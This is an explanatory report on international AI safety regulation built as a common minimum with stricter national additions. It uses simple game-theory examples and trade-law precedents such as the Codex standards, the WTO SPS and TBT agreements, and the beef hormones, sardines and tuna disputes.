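# Minimum global floors with local extensions for AI safety rules

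## What a global floor with local extensions means

A global floor with local extensions is a design for international rules in which every participating country meets a common minimum and may add stricter rules of its own. For example, European Union law guarantees employees at least four weeks of paid holiday a year, and any member state may grant more. Governments have tried similar arrangements for food, manufactured goods and the capital that banks must hold.

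Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) now share this design. The digital-rights organization GPD (2026) wants enforceable "red lines" as a minimum common denominator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) takes up a Costa Rican suggestion for shared terminology and comparable risk classes by 2027.

### The terms

The vocabulary comes from trade law and EU law, and people often use the words loosely.

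| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | A common minimum that no participating country or firm may go below | A national minimum wage |
| Ceiling | A common maximum that forbids or penalizes stricter local rules | A national law lets cities require smoke alarms in new houses but forbids them to require sprinklers |
| Local extension | A rule that a country, region or state adds above the floor | A city sets its own, higher minimum wage |
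| Minimum harmonization | Common rules that leave members free to be stricter | Neighboring countries agree on a longest legal working week, and one of them chooses a shorter one |
| Maximum harmonization | Common rules that members may neither weaken nor exceed, except where the law says so | Neighboring countries agree on one warning label for toys, and none may ask for less or more |
| Mutual recognition | Accepting goods, tests or certificates that satisfy another country's rules, without adopting the same rules | A tourist drives abroad on a license earned at home |
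| Equivalence | A finding that another country's different measures achieve the same level of protection | An importer that heats fruit to kill pests accepts fruit that the exporter chilled, because chilling kills as many |

EU directives, which bind member states to a result but let them word the law themselves, come in both kinds. *European Union directives*, a page on the EU's legal portal EUR-Lex, defines a minimum directive as one that sets standards members may exceed, often because some already do. A typical clause in the EU's cybersecurity directive, reprinted in RGPD's *Minimum harmonisation*, lets member states adopt or keep rules for a higher level of cybersecurity, provided those rules are consistent with their other obligations under EU law. Even under a floor, a country's freedom to be stricter usually has limits elsewhere in the law.

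Mutual recognition and equivalence are easier to confuse. TACD, a transatlantic forum of consumer groups, says in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that equivalence leaves two different standards intact and treats them as the same because in theory they produce similar results. Someone has to show that they do, and in farm trade it is the exporting country, according to India's farm-export agency, APEDA.

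Mutual recognition has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a country admits goods made under the seller's home rules. This is rare. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* lists the EU, the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and a few narrow cases such as organic food traded between the EU and the United States. In the weak form, which is far more common, countries recognize only each other's conformity assessment, meaning the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a rule. A laboratory in the exporting country then tests the product against the importing country's rules, and the two countries' rules remain as different as before.

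### Four designs

Countries that regulate the same product can arrange their rules in four basic ways.

The simplest arrangement is for each country to set its own rules, with no shared ones, so a firm that sells in thirty countries has to check thirty rulebooks. This is roughly the current situation for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty had no binding provisions on such models. The EU and Brazil had more than half of the 85 binding provisions that existed.

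Under mutual recognition, governments keep their own rules but accept goods or certificates from abroad. This makes trade easier without requiring governments to agree on common rules. In the strong form, however, a firm can qualify in the country with the laxest rule and then sell everywhere, so that rule becomes the effective rule for all. Countries therefore tend to want some shared minimum before they agree to mutual recognition.

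A global floor with local extensions sets minimum AI safety rules that each country can add to but not weaken. A foreign firm must meet the floor plus whatever the country of sale has added, so it still faces different rules in different countries.

The last design is one uniform rule, which sets the floor and the ceiling at the same level. This removes divergence between national rules. The OECD chapter lists the drawbacks: governments lose control over their own rules, the common rule may suit some countries badly, and regulators have less room to try something new. Enforcement can still vary, because inspectors in different countries apply the same text differently.

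Real regimes mix these designs. Countries can agree on a floor and also accept each other's test results, and they can set a uniform rule on one topic while leaving another open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI could cause a global catastrophe, argues for something in this middle ground. It says that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere but does require attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create.

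### Why AI prompts the proposal

A few countries build the leading models, and nearly all countries use them. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 59 notable models produced in the United States in 2025 and 35 in China. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, written when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates, which was not among those seven countries, was far ahead at 70.1 percent.

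Most governments have citizens who depend on AI models that another government regulates, if any does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that an AI system may cause harm outside the country where it was built. It also warns that countries may avoid safety measures that slow their own industry if they think others are not adopting comparable ones. Strict domestic rules give a country only partial protection. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even states with robust governance remain exposed, because AI systems rely on shared infrastructure and cross-border supply chains.

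Rules then raise two competing worries. The first is undercutting, in which countries loosen rules, or decline to tighten them, to attract firms or investment. When other countries respond by doing the same, the result is a race to the bottom. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move their work to another, though he names no developer that has done so. The second worry is fragmentation, in which rules differ between countries and firms must repeat compliance work or stay out of some markets. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for common technical standards, points out that the same AI system may count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another. Marwala adds that large firms can afford lawyers for dozens of regimes, but startups often cannot.

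### A two-country example

An example shows how both worries can arise from governments behaving sensibly. Countries A and B each decide whether to put a strict safety rule on their own AI developers. A strict rule in either country gives each country 3 units of safety, since both use the models. The country that adopts it loses 4 units through compliance work and lost business. Only the relative size of these numbers matters. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second.

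| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A lax** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is strict, A gets 2 by being strict as well and 3 by staying lax. If B is lax, A gets −1 by being strict and 0 by staying lax. Either way, A gets 1 more by staying lax, because a strict rule in A produces 6 units of safety, of which A keeps 3, while A bears the whole burden of 4. B faces the same payoffs, so both stay lax and get 0, when both could have had 2 by being strict.

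Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, applies the label to AI and identifies the barrier to cooperation as the lack of any third party that could enforce a bargain.

A penalty on laxity above 1 reverses each country's choice, because laxity yields 1 more than strictness. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a lax country gets 1.5 instead of 3 when the other is strict, which is less than the 2 it would get by being strict too. If the other is lax, it gets −1.5, which is worse than the −1 it would get by being strict. Both countries therefore choose to be strict and get 2 each, so neither incurs the penalty.

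If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, rather than 1, to have the same effect. If the penalty binds only A, then A goes strict while B stays lax, and A ends up at −1, worse off than if it had never signed. A therefore has good reason to wait until B signs too. Market access, the permission to sell in a country, offers one way around this. If B's firms earn more than 1 unit from selling in A, A can change B's incentives by threatening to shut out products from lax countries, which requires no world government. The threat is believable only if A can bear losing the products.

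In general, let *b* be the benefit of one country's strict rule to each country, and *c* its cost to the adopter. A country acting alone adopts the rule when *b* > *c*, and the two countries together gain from it when 2*b* > *c*. A floor is therefore useful when *b* < *c* < 2*b*, as in the example, where 3 < 4 < 6. With *n* countries the upper limit becomes *nb*, so the range widens. For example, ten countries could face a rule that costs 4 and gives each of them only 0.5. Each adoption would bring them a total benefit of 5, but no country would adopt alone, and the penalty would now have to exceed 3.5.

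A floor also has to bind the right firms. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled a regulator that sets minimum safety standards for companies that create a general-purpose model and companies that adapt it to a specific use. In their model, a weak standard on the adapters alone can backfire, while suitable standards on both act as a commitment that raises safety and performance. The model covers firms in one jurisdiction, but countries negotiating a floor would also have to choose which of these companies to bind.

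### When no floor is needed

If the benefit rises from 3 to 5 and the cost stays at 4, each country gets 6 when both are strict and still gets 0 when both are lax. When only one is strict, it gets 1 and the lax country gets 5. Each country therefore does better by being strict, whether the other is strict (6 against 5) or lax (1 against 0). Each would adopt the rule in its own interest, and an international floor would add little besides paperwork.

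Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for the most extreme case. In their model, two states either race toward superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work, or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Both states pause out of self-interest if they see the harm from a catastrophe as large enough relative to the prize for winning, and both race if they see it as small. Part of the paper's evidence that governments see this harm as increasingly large is open letters and opinion polls, which are at best an indirect guide to what a government would do.

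Their model also has a middle region, which they call Trust, where both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race but each fears pausing while the other races. The two-country example shows this if we assume that the safety benefit, 6 units for each country, arrives only when both are strict, and that the cost of being strict is still 4. Each country then gets 2 if both are strict, a country that is strict alone gets −4, and a country that isn't strict gets 0. A now wants to do whatever it expects B to do. A penalty would help, but reliable inspection might be enough, because a country that can see its neighbor complying has no reason to cheat.

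Writers on AI disagree about which of these games governments are playing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, while a LessWrong post is titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The answer probably varies with the risk. A country that would suffer most of the damage from its own developers' mistakes has a high *b* and little need of a treaty. If most of the harm would fall abroad, *b* is low and the country faces a prisoner's dilemma.

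### What an extension costs

Suppose both countries have accepted the floor, and A considers an extra rule. The rule is worth 2 to A, but it costs A's own firms 1 and B's exporters 1.5, since they must satisfy it to sell in A. A's government counts only A's net gain of 2 − 1 = 1, so it adopts the rule. Together the two countries get 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Fragmentation can therefore make the countries worse off overall even when both governments act in good faith. If B then adopts a similar rule, each country gains 1 from its own rule and loses 1.5 from the other's, so both end up 0.5 worse off than with the floor alone.

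A ceiling would prevent this, but it would also block an extension worth 3 to A with the same costs, which would leave the two countries 0.5 better off in total. The alternative is to reduce what extensions cost foreign exporters. The OECD chapter divides the burden on traders into finding out what the rules are, adapting the product, and proving to each administration that it complies. Accepting foreign test results reduces only the last of these. But if that cut the exporters' cost from 1.5 to below 1, A's original extension would become a joint gain.

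The size of these costs is hard to estimate. In one survey that the OECD cites, financial institutions perceived the cost of divergent rules as 5 to 10 percent of annual turnover, but firms that want fewer rules have some reason to overstate it.

For any real regime, the numbers in the table have to come from evidence. Do countries undercut each other when there is no floor? If there is a floor, is it enforceable, given what a country or firm loses by going below it and who would notice? How much fragmentation do local extensions cause, compared with the protection they add?

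## Food safety: Codex standards and the WTO's SPS Agreement

Governments have combined common food standards with stricter national rules since the 1960s, and since 1995 they have been able to challenge each other's rules before a trade tribunal. The common standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body, and get their legal weight from a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, the SPS Agreement. The treaty mostly works in the opposite direction from a global floor with local extensions, because it requires scientific justification for national rules that are stricter than the common standard and leaves laxer ones almost untouched.

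### How Codex makes a standard

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization set up the Codex commission to protect consumers' health and promote fair practices in the food trade. It first met in 1963 and, according to FAO, now has 188 countries and the EU as members. Its work includes the "may contain" warnings on food labels, the subject of FAO's *Global food safety standards body Codex agrees on new guidance* (2026). Many of its standards are maximum residue limits, which cap how much pesticide or animal drug may remain in food. Wirth (1998), in *European Communities Restrictions on Imports of Beef Treated with Hormones*, counts 3,019 for pesticides alone by 1993.

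A limit for a cattle drug starts with the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists who review toxicology studies and estimate how much residue people can safely eat. Government delegates on a specialist committee turn that estimate into draft limits for muscle, liver and other tissues. Governments comment on the draft in rounds as it moves through numbered steps. At Step 8, the full commission can adopt it, send it back or leave it on hold. Limits for a growth hormone given to dairy cows had been waiting at Step 8 for 17 years when the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate Report* (2012) mentioned them.

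Adopted Codex texts are not binding, since each government decides whether to copy them into national law. Wirth reports a concern that standards negotiated by so many governments may be only as strict as the least protective of them will accept.

### What Article 3 offers a government

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, covers any measure to protect human or animal health (sanitary) or plant health (phytosanitary) that may affect international trade, even indirectly. Under Article 2.2, a government may apply such a measure only as far as needed to protect health, must base it on scientific principles, and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence.

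Under Article 3 of the SPS Agreement, an importing country's legal position depends on how closely its rules follow Codex standards. Such a standard might, for example, limit a drug to 10 micrograms per kilogram of beef muscle and 50 micrograms per kilogram of liver.

| The importer's rule | Article | If an exporting country complains |
|---|---|---|
| Copies both limits, and so "conforms to" the standard | 3.2 | The WTO presumes the rule lawful, and the exporter has to overturn the presumption |
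| Copies the limit for muscle but handles liver its own way, and so is "based on" the standard | 3.1 | There is no presumption, and the exporter has to make an initial case against the rule |
| Sets both limits at 2, or bans the drug, to get more protection than Codex offers | 3.3 | The exporter has to make an initial case, and the importer then needs a risk assessment that supports the rule |

Article 3.2 is a safe harbor for governments that adopt the Codex standard in full. They don't need to do any science of their own, which saves a lot of work for a country with few toxicologists.

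Article 3.3 allows higher protection "if there is a scientific justification", or as a consequence of the level of protection a country has chosen in line with Article 5. In the beef hormones case, the WTO's appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, concluded that a government needs a risk assessment under Article 5.1 on either ground, so simply preferring less risk is not enough. It conceded that the distinction between the two grounds might be "more apparent than real".

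The government still decides how much risk to accept, including almost none. The WTO examines how the rule relates to that decision. Under Article 5.5, a country may not demand near-zero risk in one case and tolerate far more in a comparable one if the difference is arbitrary and amounts to discrimination or a hidden trade barrier. Article 5.6 rules out a measure if a reasonably available alternative protects just as well and restricts trade significantly less.

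Article 5.7 softens the test when scientific evidence is insufficient. A government may then adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, including other countries' measures. It must look for better evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time", which the agreement doesn't define.

Article 4 obliges an importing country to accept foreign measures as equivalent if the exporting country shows that they achieve the importer's level of protection and lets inspectors in to check. This does little to settle disputes in which the importer objects to the method itself, as with chicken. American processors use chlorine washes to reduce Salmonella on carcasses, and Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025) notes that the EU keeps such poultry out.

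### A conditional ceiling

None of these articles obliges a country to protect its own people up to the Codex level. If the importer in the example set its limit at 100 micrograms, ten times the Codex figure for muscle, it would arguably breach Article 3.1, which tells members to base their measures on international standards. But a WTO case requires a government willing to bring it, and a government whose exporters can sell their beef freely has no reason to do so. If the country set no limit at all, there would be no measure to examine.

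Other countries can block that country's beef at their borders, and if they use the Codex limit to do so, their measure is presumed to comply with the agreement under Article 3.2. This gives lax countries a reason to meet Codex standards for the meat they export, but not for the meat they sell at home. In this report's terms, the SPS Agreement sets a ceiling that a country may exceed if it has the evidence, and the only floor is what importers demand.

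Governments have needed a true floor for food less than the two-country example in the previous section might suggest. People who eat contaminated beef mostly fall ill in the country whose government allowed it, so each country has its own reason to regulate. Where protection lags, the cause may be a shortage of inspectors and laboratories. FAO's director-general, QU Dongyu, told the commission in July 2026 that its standards cannot deliver their benefits unless they are implemented. Under Article 9 of the SPS Agreement, members are asked to provide technical assistance to poorer members.

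### The beef hormones dispute

American cattle producers have used growth hormones since the 1950s because treated animals grow larger on less feed. *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (Johnson and Hanrahan, 2012), a report for the US Congress, says about two-thirds of American cattle are treated. In January 1989 the EU began refusing meat from animals given any of six of these hormones to promote growth.

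Johnson and Hanrahan trace the ban to the 1970s, when reports of an illegal hormone in French veal coincided with reports of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. They add that the EU was storing expensive beef surpluses at the time, and that many European farmers welcomed less competition. Health and protectionism were both plausible motives, and an outsider could not tell from the ban itself which had mattered more. The SPS Agreement tries to avoid this problem by requiring evidence of risk.

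In July 1995, six months after the agreement came into force, Codex took up standards for five of the six hormones. It usually decides by consensus, but this time it held a recorded vote. Wirth reports 33 in favor, 29 against and 7 abstentions, so the standards passed with the support of fewer than half of the 69 participating delegations. They treated the hormones as safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice, so the EU's ban was now stricter than an international standard that had consequences in trade law.

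The United States and Canada brought cases in 1996, and a three-person panel ruled in their favor in August 1997. The WTO Appellate Body's report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), kept the result but replaced much of the reasoning.

The panel had treated "based on" and "conform to" as meaning the same thing, so any country whose level of protection differed from Codex's would have been in breach unless it could justify an exception. The Appellate Body answered that the two phrases have different ordinary meanings and that the drafters had deliberately used them in different places. It added that the panel's reading would turn voluntary recommendations into binding law, and that it could not lightly assume sovereign states had agreed to this.

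The panel had also treated the right to set rules stricter than the international standard as an exception to a general rule, which the country using it would have to justify. The Appellate Body called it an autonomous right, so a complaining country has to make an initial case against the stricter rule. The stricter country still needs a risk assessment that reasonably supports its rule.

The EU had no risk assessment that supported its ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle. Of the scientific reports it submitted, those that examined hormone residues in meat concluded that the hormones were safe when farmers used them properly. The EU also submitted monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which found a general cancer risk from these kinds of hormones but had not studied residues in the meat of treated cattle. The Appellate Body considered the monographs relevant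 but not specific enough.

One scientist at the hearings, Dr. Lucier, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that eating treated meat would cause one of those cases. The Appellate Body calculated in a footnote that this could mean up to 371 cancers among the EU's 371 million people, although Lucier had been speaking only of women. It still found the estimate insufficient, since he had not studied the residues himself and the studies that had examined them suggested otherwise.

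According to the Appellate Body, a country doesn't have to show any minimum amount of risk, so the small size of the risk did not decide the case. A country may also act in good faith on a minority view among qualified scientists, and it may use a risk assessment from another country or an international organization. The assessment can include the chance that farmers misuse a drug and inspectors fail to catch them, which the panel had excluded. Misuse was probably the EU's most promising argument, because the reassuring studies all assumed good practice, but the EU had never assessed how often misuse happened or what harm it did.

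The sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, had no Codex standard. The United States and Canada declined to submit any assessment of it because they considered the material proprietary and confidential. That left almost no evidence about its safety, and the EU lost on this hormone too, because a country needs an assessment to ban a substance permanently, even when others hold the data.

#### Sanctions and settlement

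A WTO arbitrator gave the EU until May 1999 to comply. The EU kept the ban and commissioned 17 studies. In July 1999 the United States and Canada put 100 percent duties on selected European goods, up to the value of the trade that the ban was costing them. The European Commission's page on the case, *WT/DS48*, lists those amounts as US$116.8 million a year for the United States and C$11.3 million a year for Canada. The American amount was about 31 cents a year per EU resident, though the burden fell on the firms whose exports the United States had selected.

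In 2003 the EU revised the ban, prohibiting oestradiol-17β permanently and the other five hormones provisionally, which moved those five under Article 5.7. It then argued that it had complied and that the sanctions should end. *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* (Böckenförde, 2008) describes the outcome. A new panel found that the revised ban still broke the rules. The Appellate Body overturned that finding in October 2008 because the panel had put the burden of proof on the wrong side and had judged the science afresh instead of reviewing the EU's assessment. The Appellate Body could not complete the analysis itself, so the sanctions stayed in place and the legality of the new ban remained undecided.

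In 2009 the EU and the United States signed a memorandum under which the EU opened a quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States lifted its extra duties in 2011. Canada gave up its right to retaliate in 2017, Tom Miles of Reuters reported, after a wider trade agreement with the EU came into force. A further deal in 2019 reserved 35,000 of the quota's 45,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years. FreightWaves' *Deal to allow more US beef exports to EU* reports that the US government expected the deal to raise yearly duty-free sales of American beef from $150 million to $420 million. The quota did not grow, EUbusiness notes, so other exporters had to share the remaining 10,000 tonnes.

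The hormone ban was still in force in August 2025, when the European Commission called its food safety rules a "clear red line" in trade talks with Washington. After losing its case in 1998, the EU had kept the ban by accepting sanctions and later by granting market access for hormone-free US beef. A large and determined importer could therefore exceed the SPS Agreement's limit on national rules by accepting sanctions or making trade concessions. A small country facing retaliation from the same partners might well have given in.

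### What a stricter limit costs exporters

The size of the sanctions reflects what the hormone ban cost two rich exporters. The best-known estimate of what a stricter food rule costs poor exporters concerns aflatoxins, poisons that can cause liver cancer and come from molds on groundnuts, maize and other crops. In the late 1990s the EU was replacing its members' separate aflatoxin limits with common ones that were tighter than the Codex guideline.

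Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001), in *Saving Two in a Billion*, predicted the effect on African exports with a gravity model. The name comes from physics, because the model treats trade between two countries as growing with the size of their economies and shrinking with the distance between them. The researchers added the importing country's aflatoxin limit as a further influence. In simplified form, the model is

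ln *X* = *a* + *b* ln *E* + *c* ln *M* − *d* ln *D* + *s* ln *L*

where *X* is the value of exports, *E* and *M* are the incomes of the exporting and importing countries, *D* is the distance between them and *L* is the limit. The coefficient *s* says by what percentage exports fall when the limit falls by 1 percent. If *s* were 0.5, for example, then halving the limit would multiply exports by 0.5 to the power 0.5, or about 0.71, which is a loss of 29 percent.

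They estimated the coefficients from trade between nine African and fifteen European countries from 1989 to 1998, when national limits in Europe still differed, and then used them to calculate the new limit's effects. African exports of cereals, dried fruits and nuts to Europe would be 64 percent lower than under the international standard, a loss of about US$670 million a year. The stricter limit would avert about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people. With an EU population of 371 million, that is about one death every two years, or roughly $1.3 billion in lost exports for each death averted. Lost sales overstate lost income, because farmers can sell part of the crop elsewhere or grow something different. But even if the true cost were a tenth as large, few health ministries would pay that much to avert a death.

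Xiong and Beghin (2012), in *Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?*, examined what happened after the EU tightened and harmonized its aflatoxin limits in 2002. They used several methods and found no significant effect on African groundnut exports with any of them. Supply problems within the exporting countries seemed to limit trade more than the EU rules did.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The $670 million estimate is relative to trade under the Codex level, which Europe had never adopted, whereas Xiong and Beghin compared trade before and after 2002. Some European countries already had strict limits before harmonization, so the change for their suppliers was smaller than the estimate assumed. Xiong and Beghin also covered only groundnut products, and cereals and dried fruits may have fared differently.

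The prediction was also vulnerable to a common weakness of gravity models. If the European countries with tight limits also bought little African food for other reasons, such as weaker colonial ties or different tastes, the estimated effect of the limit could include the effect of those reasons. The prediction also assumed that exporters would respond to a new limit much as trade had varied with old ones, although some exporters can adapt by drying and sorting their crop better. The after-the-fact evidence deserves more weight because it measures a change that occurred, but it doesn't show that the limit cost exporters nothing. A real effect can be statistically insignificant when trade data are noisy, and exporters who keep their sales by paying for better storage and testing bear a cost that doesn't appear in trade figures.

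An outright exclusion costs exporters more than a tighter limit. In September 2026 the EU suspended imports of Brazilian meat, eggs, honey and other animal products, judging that Brazil had not sufficiently guaranteed compliance with EU rules on antibiotics and other antimicrobials in livestock. ABC News' *European Union halts imports of Brazilian goods including beef* (2026) reports that Brazil had sold the EU about $1 billion of beef the year before. Brazilian meat exporters said there was no automatic substitute for the European market because other countries buy different cuts. The economist Robson Goncalves called the suspension a political measure to protect European farmers from the EU's new trade agreement with South America. As with hormones, the facts are consistent with both a health reason and a commercial one.

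### What carries over to AI

The SPS Agreement doesn't apply to AI, because it covers only risks from pests, diseases, food and animal feed. The WTO's general law on product rules is more relevant. But an AI treaty could copy the way the SPS Agreement handles common standards, though some parts of that design would transfer better than others.

The safe harbor in Article 3.2 is the easiest part of the SPS Agreement to copy for AI. If a treaty presumed that any country applying an agreed AI testing standard was acting lawfully, governments without expert staff could adopt the standard without worrying about trade complaints. This would reduce fragmentation without forcing any country to adopt the standard. But it would do little to stop countries from undercutting each other with weaker rules, because it would reward those that regulate without penalizing those that don't. To make the standard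 a floor, the treaty would also have to oblige countries to apply it, or let them shut out models from countries that didn't.

A safe harbor also gives countries a reason to fight over the standard. In 2012 Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67, after the EU had asked for a secret ballot. The American delegation was pleased with the result but said that voting should be a rare exception. In 2023 the commission had to vote again, on another growth promoter, zilpaterol (FAO, 2023). Burkard (2017) argues in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* that Codex once resembled a club of senior officials who worked by consensus, and that the prospect of trade disputes has overshadowed it since it was linked to the WTO. Engineers who write voluntary AI standards can expect similar conflicts if a treaty gives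 their work legal force.

The requirement to justify stricter rules would be harder to apply to AI, where the evidence is newer than in toxicology and changes faster. A country that wanted to restrict a new model might have studies showing that such models can help with cyberattacks, but none on the harm this model would do under the conditions in which people will use it. The cancer monographs failed to justify the hormone ban for a similar reason. The melengestrol problem would be worse for AI, because developers hold most of the internal test results for their models and could refuse to share them, citing commercial secrecy. A treaty could avoid this by barring complaints from any country whose developers withhold the relevant evidence.

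It could also let countries require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, so that a missing study counts against the developer. Wirth notes that American law already does this for food additives and human drugs, and that the Appellate Body's ruling on the burden of proof may be especially important for such rules.

Provisional measures let regulators act while evidence is immature, but the EU's 2003 provisional ban on five hormones was still in place 22 years later. An AI version of Article 5.7 would need a short, fixed review period because a rule written for one generation of models can be out of date within a year.

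The SPS Agreement also defines a sanitary measure as one that protects people, animals or plants within a country's own territory. This limit suits food, which inspectors can stop at the border. The agreement was not written to cover a country that restricts its own AI developers to prevent a disaster elsewhere, and many foreign models would remain available over the internet in a country that restricted them.

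## Product rules: the WTO's agreement on technical barriers and AI laws

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), a sister treaty of the SPS Agreement, covers rules for toys, cars, medical devices and most other goods. Both treaties have applied since 1995. Governments have already used the TBT Agreement to question the EU's AI law. Like the SPS Agreement, it limits how governments may regulate but doesn't require them to, so it does nothing to stop undercutting. But it gives them more room to be strict than the SPS Agreement does.

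### The tests for a product rule

The agreement's main provisions concern technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or related production methods. Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking into account the risks of not fulfilling it. The article's open-ended list of objectives includes national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting health, safety and the environment. Article 5 contains a similar rule for testing and certification.

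As under the SPS Agreement, a complaining country usually has to propose a less restrictive alternative that protects equally well. For example, a country might require its own laboratory to test every imported medical scanner that uses AI. An exporting country could propose that it accept the same test from accredited laboratories abroad. If those laboratories are as reliable, the exporting country has a good case. It would have a much weaker case against the accuracy the test requires, because a lower threshold would protect patients less. In practice, the necessity test constrains a government's choice of method far more than the level of protection it chooses.

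Article 2.4 requires governments to use a relevant international standard as a basis for their rules if one exists or is nearly finished, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their objective. Under Article 2.5, a WTO panel presumes that a rule creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the listed objectives and accords with the standard.

This presumption is hard to get. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, describes how Australia claimed it for plain cigarette packaging, based on guidelines under a World Health Organization treaty. The panel held that a government claiming the presumption must prove that it meets every condition, and that its rule must match the standard more closely than Article 2.4 requires. It also found that the guidelines were not a standard, partly because they did not set product requirements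 for common and repeated use. Australia won the case on other grounds. Broad statements of AI principles, such as the OECD's, would probably not count as standards either.

Finally, if a draft rule departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade, the government must notify other members early enough for them to comment.

The largest difference from the SPS Agreement is that a strict rule doesn't need to be based on a scientific risk assessment, which the EU lacked in the beef hormones dispute. Under the TBT Agreement, scientific information is only one factor in judging a risk. A government can therefore regulate to protect people's privacy or stop them from being misled, where there may be no equivalent of a toxicology study. The TBT Agreement also doesn't list recognized standard-setters, whereas the SPS Agreement names Codex for food. Governments have therefore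 had to argue over what counts as an international standard, and two disputes about tinned fish settled most of the question.

### Sardines and tuna

In 1989 the EU reserved the name "sardines" on tins for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species that lives mainly off Europe and North Africa. Peru cans a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard allowed such species to be sold under a qualified name, such as "Pacific sardines", but the EU's rule did not. Peru complained to the WTO, whose Appellate Body ruled on the case in 2002.

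The Appellate Body rejected the EU's argument that the Codex text did not count because Codex members had not adopted it by consensus. A government may therefore have to base its own rules on an international standard it voted against.

The panel had required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body reversed this, following its reasoning in the hormones case, and held that Peru had to prove the standard was both effective and appropriate. It took "effective" to mean capable of accomplishing the EU's objectives and "appropriate" to mean specially suitable for them. Peru met this burden. The EU's defense depended on European shoppers taking "sardines" to mean only the European fish, and the panel had found this unproven for most member states. In 2003 the EU amended its rule so that other species could use the name if the tin also gave the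 scientific one.

The second dispute, known as US-Tuna II, concerned "dolphin-safe" labels. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and Mexico's fleet caught them by encircling both with a net and then releasing the dolphins. American law denied the label to tuna caught this way. Mexico wanted the United States to use the definition from a regional dolphin conservation agreement, which allowed the method as long as no dolphins were killed or seriously injured.

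In its 2012 ruling, the Appellate Body held that this definition was not an international standard, because the organization behind it was not open to all WTO members. A country could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it. The United States therefore had no duty to use the definition. Azevedo notes that requiring an invitation would have been acceptable if the invitation had followed automatically once a country expressed interest.

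The United States still lost the case because its rules discriminated. They were strict in the waters where Mexico's fleet fished and lax in other oceans, where fishing also kills dolphins. The United States responded by tightening its requirements for the other oceans, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised rule in 2018. Mexican tuna caught by encircling dolphins still could not carry the dolphin-safe label. A government can fix discrimination by applying its strict rule to everyone, so a trade complaint doesn't always weaken a local extension.

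American shops could sell tuna without a dolphin-safe label, but the Appellate Body still treated the US labelling rule as mandatory because any dolphin-safe claim had to meet it. If a government reserved the phrase "safety-tested AI" for models that pass its own tests, a panel might treat the restriction as a technical regulation, even if untested models remained on sale.

### Questioning drafts in committee

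Few disagreements reach a tribunal. Most stay in the TBT Committee, which includes all WTO members. A government that objects to another's rule can raise a "specific trade concern" there and ask for an explanation, often while the rule is still a draft. By November 2024, WTO members had made 56,314 notifications under the agreement and raised 846 concerns, about one for every 67 notifications. The WTO listed 11 disputes.

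Delegates discussed 79 concerns at the committee's 100th meeting, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada reported progress on one of them, over Indonesia's halal certification law. Raising a concern takes little effort and can influence a draft before lawmakers commit to it. But the other side doesn't have to change its rule. It doesn't even have to reply promptly, because the agreement sets no legally binding deadline for answering comments, as the European Commission tells exporters.

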